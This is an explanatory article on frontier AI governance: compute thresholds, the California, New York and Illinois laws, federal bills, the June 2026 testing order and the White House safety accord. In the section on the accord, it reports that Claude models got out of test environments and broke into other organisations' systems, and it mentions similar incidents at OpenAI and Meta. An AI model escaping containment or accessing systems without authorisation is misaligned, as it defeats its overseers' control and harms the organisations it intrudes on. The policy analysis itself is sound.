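# Government Roles and Safety Duties for Frontier AI Developers: The Proposals and the Responses

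## Background: what governments are asked to do about frontier AI

Frontier AI regulation consists of the laws, bills and agreements through which governments deal with the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, estimate that the United States has five to ten such companies and that a leading system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. The European Union adopted its AI Act in June 2024, California and New York enacted narrower laws in 2025, and Illinois did so in 2026. By early December 2026, Congress had several bills before it but had passed none. The dispute is over whether governments should go further and test models, license them, help pay for them, or own part of the companies.

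### What counts as a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at the leading edge of capability. That edge moves as models improve, which makes the term awkward to put into law, and *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) found no agreed definition of it. Some writers define it by comparison with the best models of the day, while others reserve it for models that could have dangerous abilities. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspection of AI companies, counts a system as frontier if its general performance is no more than a year behind the best.

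Legislators have mostly preferred to set thresholds by training compute, the number of operations that computers carry out while a model learns from data. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) likens it to the number of times the beads move on an abacus. The usual American threshold is 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. The EU places its heaviest duties on models above 10^25, a tenth of that. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts compute from both the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

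Compute thresholds are practical because a company can estimate how much computing a model will take before it starts, whereas nobody can be sure beforehand what the model will be able to do. A high threshold also exempts small firms, which is why *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, in the newsletter Transformer, called thresholds the best tool for lightening the burden of regulation.

Training compute has become a less reliable proxy for danger. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, which performed better with more computing time per question. The smaller o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think it was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. *Beyond Training* (2026) found no threshold regime that imposes a duty based on computing at the time of use.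 In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord (2025) gave the example of a model trained with 10^24 operations that might perform like one trained with 10^27 if given ten thousand times the computing at the time of use. He added that many techniques for doing this plateau.

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that had advanced the frontier. According to IT之家 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he also said that relying on this threshold alone had left an incident involving the model-sharing company Hugging Face outside the rules. Anthropic had backed 10^26 as a starting point when it supported SB 53, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for the models of large developers. If McCandlish is right, a statute that defines frontier models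 by the 10^26 threshold misses a good part of the frontier.

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, objects that a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs would raise costs for smaller developers and so favour the richest laboratories. He puts the leading models at about 10^27, as EconoTimes reported in *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). The lower threshold would certainly cover many more models. The research group Epoch AI has identified 33 at or above 10^25, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. Whether it would cover many more companies depends on what other test the law applies, and a test of company size would meet much of Sacks's objection. The disagreement about how much compute the leading models were trained with is harder to settle, because laboratories usually keep the figures secret.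 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the EU, the US and the UK all relied on developers' own reports, with no independent technical means of checking them.

Revenue is the most common second test. SB 53 reserves its fuller duties for "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This spares start-ups, but a laboratory that has raised billions and sells little would also fall below the threshold, however capable its models. Spending is more closely tied to the activity that worries legislators. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. They argued that companies change more slowly than models, and that some risks, such as the theft of a valuable algorithm or sabotage by an employee, are not tied to any one model. A spending test fails, however,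 when capable models become cheap to develop. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly trained its R1 model for about $6 million, although the experiments leading up to it seem to have cost far more.

The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill, combined all three measures in its July 2026 text. Under that text, a "large" developer must have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and, over the preceding 36 months, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI. For a "very large" developer, the revenue and spending thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion. The text let the regulator raise these thresholds but not lower them, which suits a world where training runs only grow, but McCandlish's figures do not fit that pattern.

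The EU regulates dangerous ability directly in part, since its officials can designate a model below the 10^25 compute threshold as a systemic risk. Sexton wants American law to have similar flexibility. Ball and Ramakrishnan see a perverse incentive in making ability the trigger, because a developer that finds a dangerous capability would bring itself under regulation and might prefer not to look. There is also no settled measure of ability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, discusses one candidate, a score for how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training, and notes that it leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows. According to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), researchers remain split over whether to keep compute thresholds, drop them, or use them only alongside more direct measures of risk.

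### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The American laws and bills address rare, very large harms. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing at least one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

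The FRONTIER Act uses the same numbers, but it adds cyber weapons to the list and does not count falls in share prices as damage. Both texts exclude lawful federal government activity and information that anyone could find elsewhere.

Under this definition, small frauds do not count as an incident, even if there are a million of them, and the definition does not mention discrimination or mass persuasion. The EU's definition is broader. Its "serious incidents" include a single death, a violation of fundamental rights and serious harm to the environment, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

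### The roles open to a government

Proposals differ in the part they give the state. The table runs roughly from the lightest role to the heaviest.

| Role | What the government does | Parallel in another industry |
|---|---|---|
| Convener | Brings companies together to make commitments | In 2016 US regulators and 20 carmakers agreed on automatic emergency braking |
| Standard-setter | Writes down what good practice is | Building codes for fire safety |
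| Recipient of reports | Collects safety plans and accounts of accidents | Airlines report accidents to investigators |
| Licensor of auditors | Decides which private inspectors may judge a company | US states license the accountants who audit company accounts |
| Tester | Examines the product itself | The US road-safety agency crashes new cars and publishes ratings |
| Licensor of models | Grants or refuses permission to release | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves new medicines |
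| Investor | Buys a stake or lends money | The US government took a stake in the chipmaker Intel in 2025 |
| Owner | Runs the enterprise or its facilities | The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company |

The order is only approximate. A government that owns a tenth of a company's shares may have less say over a release than one that licenses models, and most governments have several roles at once. The comparisons with other industries also carry assumptions. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that regulators can sensibly approve a medicine as a product because it seldom becomes riskier after it leaves the factory. Regulators supervise banks themselves, however, because a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight. They consider frontier AI closer to banking because a widely used model faces new attacks every week and its safety depends on what the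 developer continues to do.

Three public bodies recur in the debate. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with their developers. Britain's AI Security Institute does similar work, also by agreement, and has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*. Unlike these two, the European AI Office, part of the European Commission, has a statutory role, overseeing general-purpose models under the AI Act.

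### From licensing to deregulation and back

The American debate began with licensing, which is now among the more demanding proposals. On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to issue and revoke licences for AI work above a certain level of capability. In July Markus Anderljung and colleagues published *Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety*, the fullest early argument for such powers. They argued that regulators should not wait for harm, because dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse once a model is in service, and models spread fast. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting to show regulators what companies were doing, and enforcement that might extend to licences for releasing a model or even for developing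 one. Several of the authors worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and critics suspected that the incumbents wanted to keep out new competitors.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required much less than this. Developers had to report their safety test results for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold that most state bills later copied.

California then considered going further with SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It would have required developers to file safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down, and take reasonable care against "critical harms", including mass casualties and damage above $500 million. The attorney general could have sued for damages. The bill also put duties on the operators of large computing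 clusters. Experts told CSIS that even firm European supporters of AI safety would have thought it too burdensome. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could "give the public a false sense of security" while smaller ones became as dangerous. Later experience with compute thresholds has tended to support this argument about coverage, but it was hardly a reason to have no law. A year later Newsom signed Wiener's lighter SB 53, which relies on disclosure.

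By then the US government had become less willing to regulate AI. President Trump revoked Biden's order on taking office in January 2025. His AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for the removal of "onerous regulation", and an order in December set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The American and British AI safety institutes both dropped "safety" from their names. As late as March 2026, the White House told Congress not to create any new federal body to regulate AI, as Zweifel-Keegan recalled in *A view from DC*.

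In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of security flaws in major operating systems without human help, and restricted its release. Within weeks Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, was discussing a process that would release models to the public only "after they've been proven safe". Senior officials considered mandatory licensing modelled on the FDA's, according to Bullock (2026) in *Congress Should Do Something*. The order issued in June instead let developers volunteer their models for government testing before release. CAISI, which already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Then on 12 June the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5, a Mythos-class model, which in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw it from the public entirely.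 Bullock called this a de facto licensing regime, improvised from powers that Congress had designed for other purposes.

Mythos explains only part of what followed. Representative Lori Trahan cited it as her reason for joining the Republican Jay Obernolte on a federal bill, the forerunner of the FRONTIER Act. But Illinois had just passed a law requiring audits, and Zweifel-Keegan doubted that the timing of the federal draft was a coincidence. States had been legislating throughout the deregulatory period and would probably have continued without Mythos. It did change the White House's approach, and in September 2026 the White House signed a voluntary accord with six AI companies.

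Congress had three serious AI bills before it by 4 December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block a dangerous model, and none would override stronger state laws. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before any release of an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues interpret this as, in effect, writing the administration's existing practice into law.

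### The positions and what divides them

Some participants would still rely on voluntary agreements, which are quick to make and easy to revise. California requires developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The FRONTIER Act adds government-licensed private auditors, while supporters of a stronger government role want officials to test models themselves and approve them before release. Others would make developers liable in court for the harm their models cause. Another group favours public investment and ownership, partly for safety and partly to decide who shares in the gains. Most of the bills in Congress combine several of these positions.

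People who hold these positions disagree first about whether developers keep safety promises that no law enforces. If developers do, much of the legislation is unnecessary. They also disagree about who should be able to stop a model (the company, an auditor, an official or a judge) and on what evidence. In the United States, they disagree about whether Congress or the states should write the rules, and this has held up federal legislation even among people who want much the same duties.

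## Voluntary agreements instead of new law

The Trump administration prefers to ask AI developers to cooperate, where others would have Congress compel them. In March 2026 the White House published a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, which asked Congress to let existing agencies handle AI in the industries they already supervise and to let companies lead on technical standards. It also asked Congress not to create a new federal body to make rules for AI.

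The framework still left room for some legislation. Zweifel-Keegan notes that it favoured federal protection against unauthorised digital replicas and suggested that copyright holders might bargain collectively with AI companies for payment. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), Trump officials also wanted a federal law that would override state rules, but they objected to a regulator that could write binding rules for model development. Trump's order of December 2025, printed in the Federal Register (2025), had already made it US policy to seek a "minimally burdensome national policy framework for AI".

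### The case for cooperation

Voluntary agreements are quick to make. By early December 2026, Congress had passed no frontier AI law, three and a half years after Sam Altman asked a Senate subcommittee for a licensing agency. Trump signed an order on testing advanced models about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos. Six companies signed a safety accord in September and have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of December. No legislature is likely to match that pace, and AI models change considerably in the time it takes to pass a bill.

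Agreements are also easier to revise than statutes. If Sam McCandlish's figures are right, the usual American threshold of 10^26 training operations already misses many leading models. A legislature that had written that threshold into law would have to amend the law, while an official with the power to set it could change it directly. This is a good argument against putting technical details into a statute, but a weaker one against binding law, because Congress can impose a duty and let an agency update the details. The March framework opposed the kind of agency that would do so.

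A better argument for the administration's approach is that the science is unsettled. Researchers do not agree on how to measure what a model can do, let alone how to establish that it will behave as its developer intends. A test written into law too early may stay there after researchers have found a better one, and companies will meanwhile build their safety work around passing it. In *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, makes the related point that the freedom to innovate supports work on making models safe and secure as well as more capable.

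Trump himself puts most emphasis on competition with China. He describes AI as a race with a winner, a loser and no "second place", and has promised never to "stifle the growth" of the technology. The White House's fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) credits him with removing President Biden's "overreaching and harmful" AI policies and with protecting companies from the cost of complying with many different state laws. If the American lead over China is only months, a rule that delays every new model by one month would give up a significant part of it.

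How much this counts against a rule depends on whether the rule causes delay. Pre-release approval may well do so, but an audit of a company's controls need not if its engineers can keep working in the meantime. Some safety duties would help in the race, since good security makes it harder for a foreign state to steal a developer's models. Trump accepts that such theft is a concern, as the June order lists protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries among its aims. He has also not ruled out all dealings with China. In September the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, although Trump told reporters he saw little reason to cooperate further while the United States was ahead.

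Companies also worry that audits would expose their secrets. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology trade group, told the Washington Examiner that the "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing requirements in the draft House bill that preceded the FRONTIER Act could endanger trade secrets and private records. Under a voluntary arrangement, a company can negotiate what outsiders see and on what terms. The concern is reasonable because details of an unreleased model are worth stealing, but it applies to any inspection, including the voluntary ones the administration has arranged. Confidentiality rules and secure facilities would partly address it in either case.

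On the day of the September accord, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). That preference has produced two main arrangements, one that lets the government examine models before release and one that concerns how companies police themselves.

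### The June order and its opt-in review

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Less than two weeks earlier, he had postponed a ceremony for a similar measure because, Newsday reported, he feared it could weaken America's technological lead. An earlier draft had asked developers for 90 days' access to their new models. The final version cut this to about a month, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

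The review begins with classified tests of how well AI models can carry out advanced cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, consults other officials and decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". This definition is separate from the compute thresholds in state laws. It considers only hacking ability, so a model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at breaking into computers would not be covered.

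A developer that wants to take part can ask officials whether a model still under development meets the NSA's standard. If it does, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". These might be companies that run power grids or banks. The developer and the government choose the partners together, and the partners can use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

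The 30 days are a maximum, and the order sets no minimum. The period comes before the release to trusted partners, not the public release, which may come later. Some press accounts missed this distinction. Defenders could therefore have more than a month in all before criminals can use the model. But developers do not have to take part, act on the test results, or wait for the testers to finish. The order states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

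Developers liked the order. Kent Walker, Google's head of public affairs, called it an "important step forward", and Anthropic also welcomed it, according to an AFP report in Aletihad (2026). The order places little burden on them and gives them help from government specialists who know how hostile states attack computer systems.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) was more guarded. It warned of gaps in coverage if major developers declined to take part, if officials defined covered models too narrowly, or if the review was too short to find the risks. Developers who do take part may face probing questions about how they built and trained their models. The paper also pointed out that federal systems holding sensitive details of many companies' models would attract attackers, which lends some support to Hedger's complaint.

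The order gave officials until 1 August to design both the tests and the terms of access. The framework reported that month is classified. Keeping the tests secret is reasonable, because a published list of hacking tasks would help attackers and any developer that wanted to train its model to the test. But secrecy also prevents the public from checking where the NSA has set the threshold, and leaves companies outside the scheme with no published standard for judging whether their models would be covered. The order does allow officials to share their assessments with developers where they think it appropriate.

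### Whether companies wait for clearance

The review is voluntary in law, but how voluntary it is in practice is less clear. Before the June order, Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to give the government access to major new models both before and after public release. CAISI has since added more agreements, so most of the leading American developers have now agreed to let officials see their models early, though this is not the same as agreeing to wait for permission to release them.

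Some observers believe that companies now wait for government approval before release, and Hashim and colleagues regard this as the administration's existing practice. However, the clearest known intervention came after a release. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed an order disclaiming any licensing power, his administration used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5.

The two acts are legally compatible. The clause against licensing limits only what officials may do under that section of the order, and another clause preserves all of agencies' existing powers under other laws, including export control law. A developer may therefore decline the review and release its model, but the government still has other means of stopping it. What happened to Fable 5 gives companies a strong reason to secure officials' agreement in advance, even if it is not required. The Congressional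 Research Service suggested that Congress consider how the action against Anthropic would affect industry's compliance with the order.

The largest developers therefore probably seek some assurance from officials before they release a model with strong hacking abilities. Outsiders cannot easily tell how often they have delayed a release to get it. The early testing agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests, and the framework that followed is secret. This secrecy weakens the administration's case on its own terms, because a business can plan around a rule it dislikes more easily than around an official's unpublished opinion.

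### The September accord

The June order dealt with what the government could learn about a model, but by September the administration's problem was the developers' conduct. Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which Claude models got out of test environments onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. OpenAI and Meta had also reported incidents. On 29 September Trump called the heads of the industry to the White House.

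The result was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred name for all AI. He signed an executive order the same day directing federal agencies to use the term, and he asked Congress to put it into law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described the accord as formally adopting industry self-regulation as Washington's response to the incidents.

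Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Elon Musk signed for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, so some accounts list SpaceX as the signatory. Trump also signed. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the signatories, although Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI.

All six companies made the same one-page set of promises. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four layers of control that a company training and deploying frontier models should have. First, the company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during both training and use, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical risks, and make sure that the models do not break into systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team should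 check that these controls work and that someone corrects any faults. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator should make its own assessment. Fourth, an independent committee of the company's board should receive the reports and make sure that the company acts on them.

Other industries have long used this design. Banks, for example, separate the staff who take risks from those who check them, and have auditors who report to the board. Its main merit here is that staff have more than one way to get bad news to the top. According to Basu, the *New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A committee that received the safety team's reports directly might have heard those warnings, though it would still have been a committee of OpenAI's own board.

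The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. The accord allows for later legislation: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". This fits the administration's argument about unsettled science rather well, since companies would try the controls first and Congress could later enact those that worked. But the accord sets no date or test for deciding when to legislate.

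*Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (The News International, 2026) points out that the agreement names no penalty for a company that ignores it. The agreement also creates no new regulatory requirement. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. A company that ignored the agreement while claiming to comply might conceivably face a claim under existing laws against deceiving consumers or investors, but such a claim would be less likely if the company had said nothing about compliance.

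### The task force and its deadlines

At the White House meeting, Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". Clark (2026), in *Trump Unveils New Super Intelligence Force After White House Accord*, reported its creation a few days later. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs this Super Intelligence Force. Choosing an intelligence chief to oversee corporate safety promises is unusual, and suggests that the administration sees them mainly as a national security matter.

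The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), it then had 120 days to work out how the government should handle the rapid development of AI. That period would end in about mid-February 2027. The members commissioned a report from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts. The council is to evaluate risks to cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, risks from biology and other dual-use science, and the control and accountability of models. The council's remit is much wider than that of the June order, which covers only hacking.

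The accord contained no dates. On 3 December, members of the task force met the six companies and agreed on some, which the White House published that evening. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates, and the table compares them with the promises in the accord.

| Promise in the accord | What the companies agreed on 3 December |
|---|---|
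| Internal controls on models | Announce a roadmap and timeline by 31 December 2026, and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team to check the controls | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent external auditor | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, with no date for completing an audit |
| Independent board committee | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

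Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor's view that the meeting "adds heft" to a nonbinding agreement. It does, because outsiders can now ask each company on 1 January who its auditor is. But the dates are in an odd order, since the companies are to hire their auditors a month before they must have any minimum standards for the auditors to apply. When the board committees meet in January, they may have a signed contract but no findings. The wording on the committees is also softer than the rest. According to the White House statement that Reuters quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company "will aim to" have its committee meet.

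At the same meeting, officials and companies also discussed recent discoveries by AI companies that bear on cryptography, a subject outside the accord. They repeated the government's assessment that these discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The discussion lends some support to the administration's argument for flexibility, because a standing group of officials and executives can take up a new danger within weeks, whereas a regulator might first have to establish that it had authority over it. But the group can do this only while the companies choose to attend.

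### Objections to the accord

Safety advocates responded to Trump's phrase "morally binding" by saying that morally binding is not the same as enforceable. Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told Rugaber and colleagues that only "robust legal liability, regulation" and an end to the race between developers could reduce the harm to Americans. In his view, the race drives companies to make unsafe decisions whose consequences fall on the public. If he is right, a promise of good conduct does not address the cause, because a company that slows down still loses ground to rivals that don't.

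The sums involved make this plausible. Basu reports that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a possible valuation of more than $2 trillion. In its prospectus, the company warned buyers that its AI might bring "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. There is also some evidence against it. The day before the accord, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, and Altman said the company would put off its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions". The record of earlier promises is the best evidence of whether such restraint will last when it becomes expensive.

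Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the hacking incidents. He expects the consequences of such incidents to grow as models improve. Others complained that the language was vague. Rugaber and colleagues add that the companies were already doing some of what they promised, or had promised it before. Such an agreement can still be useful if it brings the less careful companies up to the level of the rest, but the six did not have to change much to sign.

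The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, treated the accord in its newsletter as a set of voluntary commitments. In *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (2026), Hiscott and Hendrycks also reported the launch of Team Human, a public movement demanding an international agreement to slow AI down. Better auditing would not satisfy that demand, because the accord places no limit on what companies may build or how fast they may build it.

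Even Amodei, one of the signatories, called the accord only "a start". He told reporters that the technology had "very real risks" and that how to address them was "still under discussion".

Some members of Congress have responded to the accord by drafting bills. Opponents blocked a proposal for an AI Safety Board on the day of the signing, but in early December Hashim and colleagues counted three serious bills. Each would create a new federal regulator, contrary to the March framework's instructions to Congress. The sponsors evidently think a law is still needed despite the accord.

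The administration answers that the companies have already accepted the responsibility critics want to impose on them. Trump said he was seeing "tremendous self-policing" and that the executives understood the need for it. His adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president's leadership. Officials can also cite the December deadlines as evidence that the promises are becoming more definite, and the sentence about codification as evidence that they have not ruled out a law.

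This answers the charge of vagueness better than the charge that nobody can enforce the promises. It also makes the administration's own arguments harder to defend. Internal controls and outside audits appear in state laws and federal bills as well as in the accord. If six of the richest companies in the world can adopt them without losing the race with China or giving away their secrets, it is hard to see why a law requiring the same things of the same companies would do much more damage. The administration can still object to provisions such as fines, fixed definitions or auditors the company has not chosen, but those objections concern how to write a law, while the March framework argued against having a regulator at all.

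### Resilience before regulation

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan give a different reason for looking beyond rules for developers. In "The missing quadrant in responses to AI", published in November 2026, they place themselves between people who expect superintelligence to remake society and people who want to defend things as they are. They accept that AI is transformative and that models will keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change, which is slower.

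They take seriously the possibility that AI systems will do AI research themselves, but do not assume that superintelligence must follow. They also see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematical proofs, and how well it does on open-ended ones. They therefore think the urgent work is largely outside the laboratories. They want governments and other bodies to reform their institutions, and they consider societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

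Resilience here means a society's capacity to limit harm and recover from it, including harm from a model that nobody managed to stop. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), explained the idea with the example of fraudulent email. A request for a persuasive message does not show whether the user is a salesman or a thief, so most of the protection has to come from later defences such as email filters and browsers. These defences work whichever model the thief uses and do not depend on any developer's good faith.

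The administration and advocates of resilience both place less weight on a new regulator for developers than many safety groups do, but they differ sharply on whom the public should rely on. Under the accord, the public relies on six companies, whereas a policy of resilience would mean relying on hospitals, banks, software firms and public agencies, nearly all of which would need money and skilled staff to do the job.

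Parts of the June order would serve this purpose. Trump told agencies to extend cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate, to state and local authorities and to operators of critical infrastructure such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. He also ordered the Treasury to form a clearinghouse in which the government, AI companies and infrastructure operators would find software flaws and coordinate their repair. The Congressional Research Service noted that the order relies on existing appropriations and that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

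The case for resilience is strongest where defenders can act in time, as when they learn of a software flaw before attackers do. It is weaker for an engineered disease, which may spread faster than any health service can respond, or for a model that has escaped its developer's control. Defenders also often need information that developers have. A local utility could gain much from early use of a powerful model, but under the June order it gets this only if the developer agrees to take part.

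## Legal duties to publish safety plans and report incidents

California, New York and Illinois require the largest frontier AI developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model, and report the most serious incidents to officials. None of the three states requires developers to get permission before releasing a model. The European Union imposes similar duties, but its fines are much larger and its regulator can examine models itself.

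### The case for compulsory disclosure

The leading developers published safety frameworks before any law required it. Twenty companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, which CSIS counts among the lightest of the nine sets of rules it compared. These commitments created no legal duty, though a company that later dropped one might embarrass itself.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and the state Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation, according to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025). Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes the law as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into enforceable accountability. In its findings, the legislature acknowledged that the major developers already published frameworks, but said that not all of them reported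 consistently or in enough detail. The law should therefore matter most to companies that disclose little and to any company tempted to drop a promise once it becomes expensive.

Supporters also value disclosure because it can inform legislators. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on SB 53 from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may write bad rules into law if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. Under SB 53, companies design their own precautions, because they have much of the expertise, and disclose the evidence behind them. Officials can then check the companies' claims and use what they learn to write better rules. The phrase "trust but verify" comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047.

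This argument appeals to people who dislike detailed regulation. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. The argument also addresses the White House's point about unsettled science, because requiring developers to explain their tests does not write any particular test into law.

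The burden looks modest too. A developer can put the required information in a system card, the technical document that usually accompanies a new model, and may publish it on the day of release. The duty therefore need not delay a release, which greatly weakens the argument about losing the race with China. But a duty that is light because companies already do most of what it requires will also change little at those companies. The paperwork will increase from January 2027, when a developer will answer to three states with different agencies and deadlines. This is one of the complaints behind federal attempts to override state laws.

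### What the three states require

The New York and Illinois legislatures borrowed heavily from California's SB 53. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that all three laws share a core template, with closely matching definitions and thresholds. SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, and the other two laws take effect a year later. The table compares their main terms. The New York terms come from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the Illinois terms come from summaries in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) and Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026).

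| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency; also the Attorney General for incidents |
| Published framework | Describes how the company "approaches" ten subjects | Describes "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten | Required of large developers |
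| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if life is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None | Yes, with stronger internal reporting duties |
| Outside audit | Optional | Optional | Annual from 1 January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

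All three laws use SB 53's revenue threshold to separate large frontier developers from smaller ones. In California and New York, even the smaller developers must report critical safety incidents and publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses and any general restrictions on them. Only large developers have to write a framework and summarise their risk assessments.

The main penalty clauses in those two states also apply only to large developers. A start-up that trained a model above the compute threshold and then concealed a deadly incident would break the law, but the state's Attorney General could not fine it under that clause. Legislators presumably wanted to spare small firms, but they could have lowered the fine for them instead of omitting it.

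A framework must explain how the company decides that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what precautions it then takes, and whether it uses outsiders to check them. It must also cover cybersecurity for unreleased model weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy a model. California and New York extend the duty to models a company uses internally, and large developers must send officials confidential summaries of the risks from this use, normally every three months. This extension is sensible because a developer may use a model in its own research long before it sells access.

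When a large developer releases a model, it must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Illinois requires the same summaries, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Because California and New York allow developers to publish at release, critics may not see the safety evidence until the public is already using the model.

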